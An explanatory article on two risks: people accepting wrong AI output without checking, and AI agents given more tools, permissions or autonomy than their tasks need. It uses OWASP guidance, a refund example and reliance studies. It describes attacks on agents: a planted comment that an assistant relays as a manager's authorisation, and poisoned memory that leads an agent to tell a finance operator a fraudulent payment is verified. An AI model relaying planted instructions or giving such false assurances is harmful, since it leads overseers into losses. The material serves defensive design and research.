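# Overreliance on AI Output and Excessive Agency: Risks to Compliance and Reputation, and the Design of Human Approval

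## Trusting AI output and letting AI act: two different risks

Overreliance and excessive agency are two ways an organisation can place too much trust in an AI system. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or handing the AI a decision it should not make, without adequate checking. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, so that a bad output can become a damaging action. A common safeguard is human approval, where a person reviews what the system proposes and allows or refuses it. Many laws and company policies assume that this person will notice a bad proposal.

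Much of the vocabulary for these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The guidance used here covers systems built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text. LLMs sometimes state false content as fact, which is called hallucination. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* attributes this to models filling gaps in their training data with statistical patterns, so that an invented answer sounds as good as a correct one.

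An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, with each result shaping the next step. A tool is a function through which the agent reads or changes something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Agents and simpler chatbots are both open to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the system reads and the system follows them. The weakness is structural because, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained to ReversingLabs, another security company, language models receive instructions and data through one channel and have no equivalent of the mechanism that lets a database separate a command from a value a customer typed in.

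### One refund, three designs

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. A customer asks for €180 back on a coat she bought 45 days ago. The shop's AI refund assistant can read her order and the returns policy, but it hallucinates a 60-day limit and concludes that she qualifies. Depending on how the shop has set it up, the assistant may then (a) draft an answer that a clerk sends, (b) pay the refund itself, or (c) prepare the refund and ask a clerk to click "approve".

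| Design | Who decides | Where a check could stop the error | How fast harm follows | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Drafting | The clerk | Before the clerk sends the reply, and again before anyone pays | The customer has a false promise at once; money leaves only after a further step | Order date and policy text next to the draft, and time to read them |
| (b) Paying | Nobody at the moment of payment; whoever set the permissions decided in advance | In the payment system | Within seconds, and again with every similar request | Hard limits on amount, recipient and number of refunds |
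| (c) Approval | The clerk, on the basis of what the assistant shows | At the click, and in the payment system | Within seconds of the click | Independent evidence for the clerk, plus the same hard limits |

The drafting assistant can cause harm only through the clerk. If she sends the reply without opening the order, that is overreliance, because she had access to the purchase date and the policy and used neither. Tighter permissions would not help, since the assistant can only read and write text. The shop may also be at fault if it expects her to clear a message every twenty seconds, because she can't realistically check replies at that pace.

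No one reads the paying assistant's output before it takes effect, so there is no reader who could be careless. That alone does not make its agency excessive. A shop may reasonably want automatic refunds of up to €50 to the card the customer paid with, and an assistant whose tool can do only this has the agency its task needs. Its agency is excessive if the tool can also pay €5,000, or pay into a bank account the customer has just typed in. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, describes a similar case in which a support bot that should only look up orders can also issue refunds, because its credential grants more access than the task requires.

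OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the vulnerability as one that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It names three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A better model would hallucinate the 60-day limit less often, but the payment tool would remain open to the next error or prompt injection. OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorisation in the downstream system, here the payment system, rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. With a €50 cap in that system, the €180 refund fails regardless of what the assistant concluded about the policy.

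The two risks also differ in how they can be detected. An auditor can find excessive agency before anything goes wrong by comparing the assistant's permissions with its task. Overreliance is harder to detect in advance because, as long as the drafts are correct, a clerk who reads every draft produces the same record as one who reads none. The difference appears only when a draft is wrong and somebody notices the result.

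A manager can take both risks in a single decision. Some refunds require judgement, for instance when a regular customer has a good excuse for being late. A manager who lets the assistant settle those cases has given it a decision it should not make, which is overreliance, and has probably given it wider payment powers to settle them, which is excessive agency.

### Why the approval click can fail in both ways

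Design (c) seems a cautious compromise because the assistant does the tedious work and a human makes the final decision. OWASP's entry on excessive agency tells developers to require human approval before high-impact actions, and its entry on misinformation recommends training human reviewers to avoid overreliance on AI-generated content. Human approval reduces the risk of excessive agency only to the extent that the organisation has dealt with overreliance.

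In the shop, the clerk sees a button in a box with the text "Refund €180, purchase within policy", which the assistant wrote. If "within policy" is wrong and she clicks without checking, she has accepted a wrong output, as she might with a drafted letter, but this time the shop also pays out money. The shop may also have given the refund tool very wide powers because a person approves each payment. Her click then authorizes whatever the tool can do, including things the box did not show, such as a changed bank account.

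A little arithmetic separates the two contributions. Let *N* be the number of refunds the assistant proposes, *p* the share that are wrong, *c* the clerk's catch rate (the share of the wrong ones that she blocks) and *L* the largest loss the tool permits on one refund. The expected loss can then be at most

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

If an AI proposes 1,000 refunds, 2% of them wrong, and a clerk catches half of the errors, ten bad refunds go through. With a limit of €50 per refund, they cost the shop at most €500; with a limit of €5,000, they cost up to €50,000. If the clerk gets used to clicking "approve" and catches only one error in ten, 18 bad refunds go through, and the maximum losses rise to €900 and €90,000. These figures are invented, but the relationship is general. Overreliance lowers the reviewer's catch rate, *c*, and excessive agency raises the possible loss per error, *L*.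 The maximum total loss is the number of missed errors multiplied by *L*, so a weak reviewer is a much more serious problem when the tool has broad powers.

An attacker can exploit both risks at once. A customer might write in the comment field of the returns form that a manager has already authorised a payment of €5,000 to a new account. If the assistant repeats this in its summary, the clerk reads "authorised by manager" in the shop's own software, in the same type as the rest. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people perceive attacks delivered through AI agents, found that security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent, so a warning label is not a reliable fix.

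The drafting and approval designs also affect the records, because a person takes the final action. The log will probably show that the clerk approved the payment at 14:05. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a vendor's summary of one OWASP entry, says that auditors see the human's action, while the agent's part in it becomes invisible to investigators. Unless the shop also stores what the assistant displayed, a later inquiry will find only evidence of the clerk's carelessness.

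### The two risks in the OWASP lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the security risks that its contributors consider most pressing. It has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. The first list, published in 2023, ranked the two risks separately, with Excessive Agency eighth and Overreliance ninth.

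OWASP's *LLM09*, the Overreliance entry in that list, described the risk as "people or systems" trusting erroneous output without oversight or confirmation. In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, and a developer installs a malicious package that an attacker has published under that name. OWASP's later entry on misinformation explained that attackers look for names that coding assistants often invent. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, and the assistant needs no permissions, because the developer trusts the recommendation and installs the package.

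The 2025 edition of the OWASP list, dated November 18, 2024, moved Excessive Agency up to sixth and dropped Overreliance as a separate entry. Misinformation took ninth place, and its entry treats overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the effects of false output worse. Respan describes the change as a shift of focus from the user's behaviour to the output. OWASP kept human oversight and reviewer training among the remedies, so little of the advice was lost. But the heading now refers to a defect of the model, and a company that works through the list by its headings could reduce hallucinations and consider the item finished without checking whether its staff read AI output before sending it.

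In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list, in which Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third and Misinformation from ninth to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by an application-security vendor, calls the rise of Excessive Agency the biggest on the list, but Unbounded Consumption, the entry on runaway computing use and cost, rose further, from tenth to sixth. Excessive Agency probably rose because companies have changed what they deploy. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, file access and multi-step tasks had become the norm. In the refund example, shops have been moving from using AI for drafting to letting it pay refunds.

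The Misinformation entry changed in scope as well as rank. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new definition covers wrong or unsupported output that is believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's next action. It therefore covers "systems" again, as the 2023 wording did. For example, the entry now includes a hallucinated returns policy whether a clerk believes it or a payment tool receives it.

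Citations that use entry numbers should include the year, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the current one.

### What the 2026 incident data can show

Earlier editions ranked the risks on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, the project team also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read these records and that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gives the community vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project leaders defend this cautious split by saying that the list is a consensus product and that a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

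If a hypothetical entry ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident record, its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. The incident record would raise it by about two places but leave it in the lower half of the list. OWASP may combine scores differently, but something similar happened to Misinformation, which finished seventh after ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident record. Invicti and Respan both report that this gap between the vote and the record was the widest on the list. For Excessive Agency, the two agreed.

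For prompt injection, the vote and the incident data disagreed in the opposite direction. It came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on raw incident counts. The project leaders attribute this to defence, saying that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because a risk that is usually blocked and a risk that seldom arises would both leave few records. Reading a low count as a sign of good defences for one entry and a high count as a sign of real danger for another also risks interpreting each count to suit the ranking. Both readings may be right, but supporting them requires evidence from outside the incident data, such as the number of attempts that defences blocked.

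The larger limitation is that the corpus has no denominator. The shop in the example knows that ten bad refunds went through in 1,000 proposals, a rate of 1%. OWASP has collected the equivalent of the ten bad refunds from many organisations, but not the equivalent of the 1,000 proposals. Its figures can show that a type of failure occurs in practice and what share of the recorded cases it makes up. They can also show practitioners where their worries differ from the record, which was the purpose of the exercise. They cannot give the chance that a particular assistant will fail this year, and a growing count might reflect more failures, more use or more diligent reporting.

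Public databases probably undercount cases of overreliance, though nobody can say by how much. Vulnerability databases hold flaws that somebody found and reported, and a database of harms depends on harm becoming visible. If a clerk sends a customer a wrong answer from an AI system and the customer never questions it, there is no record of the error. Cases where a person approved the AI's output are especially likely to be missing, because the log shows an ordinary human decision.

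The Misinformation count also doesn't measure overreliance alone, because it includes both cases where a person believed a false output and cases where software used one as input. Some incidents could fit more than one category. If the assistant that can make payments refunds the coat because of a hallucinated policy, a classifier could reasonably choose Misinformation for the false belief or Excessive Agency for the unchecked payment. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, noted more generally that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Averaging the two gives a sensible order for addressing the risks but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

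The project leaders advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle but expects the industry to respond with more gates and approval steps. He argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh in every run. This is a good objection to signing off an agent once and then leaving it alone. It is weaker against requiring a clerk to approve a single payment, because the amount, the order and the receiving account are all settled before the clerk decides.

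### Misplaced trust in agents

Since December 2025, OWASP has kept a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools, carries memory between sessions and affects other systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it needed to cover agent security in more depth. Fidelis Security reports that OWASP treats one of the new entries, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, as the successor to Excessive Agency for agents.

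Overreliance reappears in this list as the ninth entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which people approve something harmful because an agent made it look sound. Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates it in *Agentic Security* with a case very close to design (c). An attacker plants a false entry in an AI assistant's memory. The assistant relies on that entry when it checks a supplier payment, then reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A finance operator reads this assurance and approves the fraudulent payment.

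The example is useful because the organisation had followed the usual advice. A person had to approve the payment, and the attack worked by getting her to approve it. She lacked information that the attacker had not already influenced through the assistant, such as the supplier's bank details from the company's own records.

The entry is narrower than overreliance because Sotiropoulos defined it as attackers exploiting users' excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. The launch article he wrote with colleagues described it more loosely, as confident and polished explanations that mislead operators, and didn't mention an attacker. Under the stricter definition, the case of the clerk who approves the €180 refund because of an ordinary hallucination belongs under Misinformation in the LLM list, not under this entry.

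## Why people accept wrong AI answers, and what helps them check

An ordinary hallucination, with no attempt at deception, can lead the clerk to approve a refund outside the policy if it reads well, customers are waiting and she sees no reason to doubt it. Psychologists studied this kind of mistake in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, where operators rely on it too much, from disuse, where they ignore it although it would help. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The bias leads to errors of commission, such as following a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it largely to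 attention, since people with several tasks tend to neglect the automated one, and found it in experts as well as novices.

An alarm monitors one thing, and its users can learn over months how often it is wrong. Users have less basis for judging a chatbot's reliability, because it answers almost any question in fluent prose and gives reasons for its answers.

### From a fluent answer to an accepted one

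In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three things that experiments often lump together. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may need checking, verification means checking it against another source, and reliance means letting it affect the decision. The clerk may never suspect the 60-day limit. She may suspect it but send the reply anyway because the queue is long, or she may open the policy and misread it. Of the 18 studies tabulated in the paper, only two examined scepticism and six examined verification, while nearly all measured reliance. Researchers therefore know much more about how often people end up with a wrong answer than about which step failed.

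Readers may doubt an answer because of what it says, for example if it contradicts itself or something they know. They may also doubt it because of the type of content, as when a clerk has learned that the assistant often gets time limits wrong. But as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the answer itself often gives no cause for doubt, because a hallucination can read as well as a correct answer.

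Even a suspicious reader has to decide whether a check is worth the effort. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *D* the damage from accepting it and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p* × *s* × *D* > *k*.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and the two minutes it takes the clerk cost €1. For the €180 coat, a check saves €3.24 on average, which is more than it costs, so she should open the order. For a €20 scarf it saves only 36 cents, so she should not. If a better model gets only one answer in 500 wrong, the saving on the coat falls to 32 cents, and even a careful clerk would stop checking it. Better models therefore give people a good reason to check less, and the remaining errors then go unchecked.

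In practice the clerk doesn't know *p* and has to guess it, partly from how the answer reads. The shop also bears the damage from a wrong answer, while the time spent checking counts against her if her manager tracks how many messages she clears in an hour.

### Measuring reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice, as opposed to how much they said they trusted it. The distinction matters because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Three measures follow from comparing people's decisions with the correct answers:

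- The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. It equals one minus the catch rate.
- The underreliance rate is the share of right AI answers that people reject.
- Appropriate reliance, expressed as a number, is the share of all decisions in which people either follow a right answer or override a wrong one.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A clerk follows 81 of the right answers and six of the ten wrong ones. Her underreliance rate is 10%, her overreliance rate is 60%, and her appropriate reliance is (81 + 4) / 100 = 85%. A colleague who accepts every answer unread scores 90% for appropriate reliance. He scores higher only because the assistant is usually right, and he would catch none of its errors. Raees and Papangelis likewise object to counting agreement with an accurate system as appropriate reliance, since such a user is merely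 complying.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to assess radar operators, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to say yes. Its measure of discrimination is

*d′* = *z*(share of right answers followed) − *z*(share of wrong answers followed),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. People who follow right and wrong answers equally often have a *d′* of zero, however often that is. For the clerk, *d′* is *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.60), or about 1.0. If a new interface makes people follow both right and wrong answers more often and leaves *d′* where it was, it has made the AI more persuasive without making its users better judges.

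### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat right and wrong answers that look alike. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, including those in a small online replication of the first experiment. Participants solved seven puzzles of a type where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

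The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, always with a short rationale. Participants typed their own final answers and could ignore the chatbot.

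Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In signal detection theory, *d′* measures how well people distinguish the two. Here it is *z*(0.93) − *z*(0.80) = 1.476 − 0.842, or about 0.63, which is weak discrimination. Under the theory's usual assumptions, someone with this *d′* who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

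People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With access to the chatbot, participants solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so they understate the effect on people who used it. In the second experiment, participants who had no time limit and consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

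Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, so they lacked the doubt that might have prompted them to check the policy. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

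In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The table adds *d′* to the published rates.

| Condition in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d′* |
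|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chatbot available | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selectively people followed the chatbot, so the negative value doesn't mean that hurried people prefer wrong answers. Discrimination was close to zero even without the time limit. Participants became better judges only when they had reward and feedback (last row). They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, up from 20%, and followed slightly more of the right ones, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

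The 80% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence, because many participants who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it without help. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people are already tempted to give, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, which compares people with and without access to the chatbot, is a better estimate of the harm it did. Shaw also told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully represent everyday AI use.

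### What payment for accuracy changes

The third experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested money without feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would invent an answer. The model they used was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

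In the fourth experiment, participants declined 32% of the questions when they had neither AI advice nor payment, but only 2% when AI advice was available. Although they answered more questions with AI, they got fewer right (11%, compared with 28% without it). In the third experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The results were similar in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries.

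Payment had a modest effect. Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When reminded of these terms at every question, participants with access to AI declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, and answered 16% correctly, up from 11%. They asked for advice on 4.5 of six questions, down from 5.3. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. Paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question.

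Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice almost always wrong to rule out the explanation that people were sensibly using a good tool. A participant who distrusted all AI advice would therefore have done well, so the gain from payment can't show whether people got better at recognising wrong answers or just followed fewer answers of any kind. Marcoccia and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation.

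Payment had a much smaller effect here than reward and feedback had in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, probably for two reasons. Shaw and Nave's participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, so they could find out that the chatbot was unreliable. They could also check an answer by working through the puzzle, whereas nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning. A bonus for accuracy is therefore likely to help staff most when they can check answers and soon hear about their mistakes. The refund clerk can check, because the order is one click away, but she hears about a wrong approval only if somebody complains or audits it.

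### When following the AI is the better policy

However, if people have learned from daily use that a chatbot is usually right, following it is a sensible habit, which an experimenter can exploit by supplying wrong answers. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was wrong about half the time, and the film advice was nearly always wrong. Current models do far better on most ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found them frequently correct on all but the hardest. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's work from their own business school, accepts that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

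People gain less from rejecting AI answers as the AI becomes more accurate, and can end up worse off. Participants in the first experiment rejected about 7% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and across all the experiments nearly three quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, people who reject answers at these rates lose about 3.5 right answers and gain about 7. If only five are wrong, they lose almost 7 and gain less than one. Once the AI is right more than roughly two thirds of the time, people who judge its answers this poorly would do better to accept them all. This assumes that they would reject answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, which is unlikely to hold exactly, but the direction is clear.

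Medicine may offer a case where the AI has a large lead. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors in the comparison solved 19.9%, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). Those restrictions probably exaggerated the system's lead over doctors in ordinary practice. Still, a doctor who had the system's advice under the same conditions, and overrode it at every disagreement, would have gained nothing from it.

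These figures compare the system with physicians, so they don't show how well physicians would do with its help. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the same models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. People can reach wrong answers even with an accurate model, because they have to give it the right information and recognise which part of its reply matters.

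A model's average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To count as reliable on a family, a model had to be right in four tries on each of the four variants, 16 answers in all. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest models did far worse.

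The errors of one model with 97% accuracy clustered in certain types of questions. It got 16 answers in a row right much more often than the roughly 61% of the time expected if its errors were random (0.97 multiplied by itself 16 times). Visual perception alone accounted for 73% of its wrong answers. Clustering makes checking easier, because people who know where the weak spots are can concentrate on them. But people can't find these weak spots by asking what a human would find hard. A clerk who has watched an assistant untangle a complicated complaint will probably not think to check whether it has read the date correctly on a photographed receipt.

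Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly and at least three of four human testers had solved. Even after this selection, individual testers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try, so the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. The selection also makes the exam a poor guide to everyday error rates.

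These findings justify following a strong model on most questions, especially when people can't check the answer independently. They also show why that policy conflicts with human review. A shop that wants the most accurate refund decisions on average may be right to tell its clerks to accept the assistant's answers, but it can't then count the clerks as a safeguard, because someone who accepts every answer catches no errors.

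### Remedies that change judgement and remedies that change only compliance

Many proposed remedies show users more of the basis for an AI's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 real cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others saw decomposed advice, which added separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical data alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

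Appropriate reliance was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among those who saw the decomposed advice with explanations. The second group scored higher because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was right three times out of four. They followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the first group, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. They were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong, with a *d′* of about 0.38 compared with 0.31. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have given the first group 55.8% and the second 56.4%. Every group did worse than the 75% they would have reached by following the AI every time.

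Participants followed the advice more when the photographs and the technical data led to the same verdict, but disagreement between the two made no difference to their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had deliberately made agreement uninformative by having the AI be right in 75% of cases whether or not the two agreed. The experiment therefore shows that extra detail can persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is correct. In a real system, agreement may well be a sign of a correct answer, so people who rely on it aren't necessarily making a mistake. Because disagreement didn't signal an error in this experiment, the results don't show whether people would respond to it if it did.

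Explanations alone did little better. In the same experiment, they raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that people overrode stayed at about 40%. The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. The wider evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of common interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the experiments they reviewed, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something the reader can look up, as in "purchased on 3 March, policy allows 30 days".

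The evidence for citing sources is stronger. Sources make answers easier to check, which lowers *k* in the formula above, and Blanchard and colleagues count them among the few features that research links to less reliance on incorrect answers. Yet readers often don't open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had vetted those sources for quality, so the links may have helped mainly by looking credible. If so, a respectable link could also lend undeserved trust to a wrong answer, as happened with lawyers who filed invented citations. Sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones when people read them, but otherwise may only change how often people follow the AI.

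In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the window, one click away, and left out the publishers' names. The 208 participants decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They consistently named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less turned to the evidence. The people most at risk of accepting a wrong answer may therefore be the least likely to look at the evidence that would expose it. Every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much access to it improves people's judgment.

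Stated uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if the system expresses it more often when it is wrong. If an assistant adds "I'm not sure" to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a clerk who checks only the marked answers will examine most of the errors and few of the correct answers. If it adds the same words to every answer, they can make her more cautious in general but can't help her choose which answers to check. Warren and colleagues cite research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues report that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

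General warnings, like an assistant that is always unsure, don't show people which answers to check. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more effective, improving error checking in three types of task. A shop would probably gain more by telling its clerks that the assistant often misreads dates on receipts than by printing a disclaimer under every draft.

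With abstention, the system gives no answer when its answer is likely to be poor. The software, rather than the person, then has to separate good answers from bad ones, which helps if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave participants personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. When the adviser was selective, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received, apparently because weighing constant recommendations against their own opinions is tiring. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less.

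The adviser abstained at random and its advice was always appropriate, so the experiment measured only how abstention changes people's willingness to follow advice. More acceptance was an improvement among the self-described experts, who otherwise tend to ignore good advice. In ordinary use, it could also be risky, because people who know that the system gives no answer when its confidence is low may assume that every answer it gives has already been checked.

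Making people answer first keeps the assistant from influencing their initial judgement. The clerk decides whether the coat qualifies before she sees the assistant's answer. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the assistant is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree 230 times, and those disagreements will include 40 of the assistant's 50 errors. If she looks up the policy only when they disagree, she can catch those 40 errors with 230 lookups instead of 1,000. The method improves discrimination here because her answer adds information that the assistant's answer doesn't contain.

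Evidence for the approach is encouraging but incomplete. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which techniques of this kind reduced overreliance but required more effort. Less overreliance doesn't establish that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they may also reject more right answers. The gain also shrinks when people and the AI make the same mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, many participants would have given the chatbot's wrong answer themselves, so agreement would have reassured them about an error. The same would happen in the shop if the clerk and the assistant both relied on the same outdated page for the returns policy.

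Requiring a first answer may also make laboratory results look better than everyday practice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided in several steps, typically giving their own answer, then seeing the AI's advice, then giving a final answer. Researchers use this sequence to see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Most office software shows the AI's draft immediately, so users have no earlier judgement of their own to compare it with.

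## How AI agents come to have more power than their task needs

A clerk can check an assistant's answer against her own or against its source only if she sees the answer before it takes effect. An agent with tools may act before anyone reads its output. The damage it can do then depends on which tools the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) chose, how it set up the accounts behind them, and which actions it decided need review. Deployers usually give an agent too much power without meaning to, because a broad tool was ready to install while a narrow one would have taken time to build, or because a narrow permission kept interrupting the work.

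### Functions, permissions and autonomy

The three root causes that OWASP names for excessive agency sit in different places, so they need different fixes.

Excessive functionality means the agent can call functions its task doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may install a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. A tool the team tried during development and later replaced may still be available to the agent. Open-ended tools add the most excess functionality, especially a shell, which runs any command the agent writes. For an agent that only has to save its results to a file, OWASP advises building a tool that writes files and does nothing else.

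An agent has excessive permissions when the accounts its tools use can do more in the connected systems than the task needs. A tool for looking up products may log in to the database with an account that can also add, change and delete records. A tool that should open only one employee's documents may use a shared administrator account that can open everyone's.

Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without any check outside the model. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

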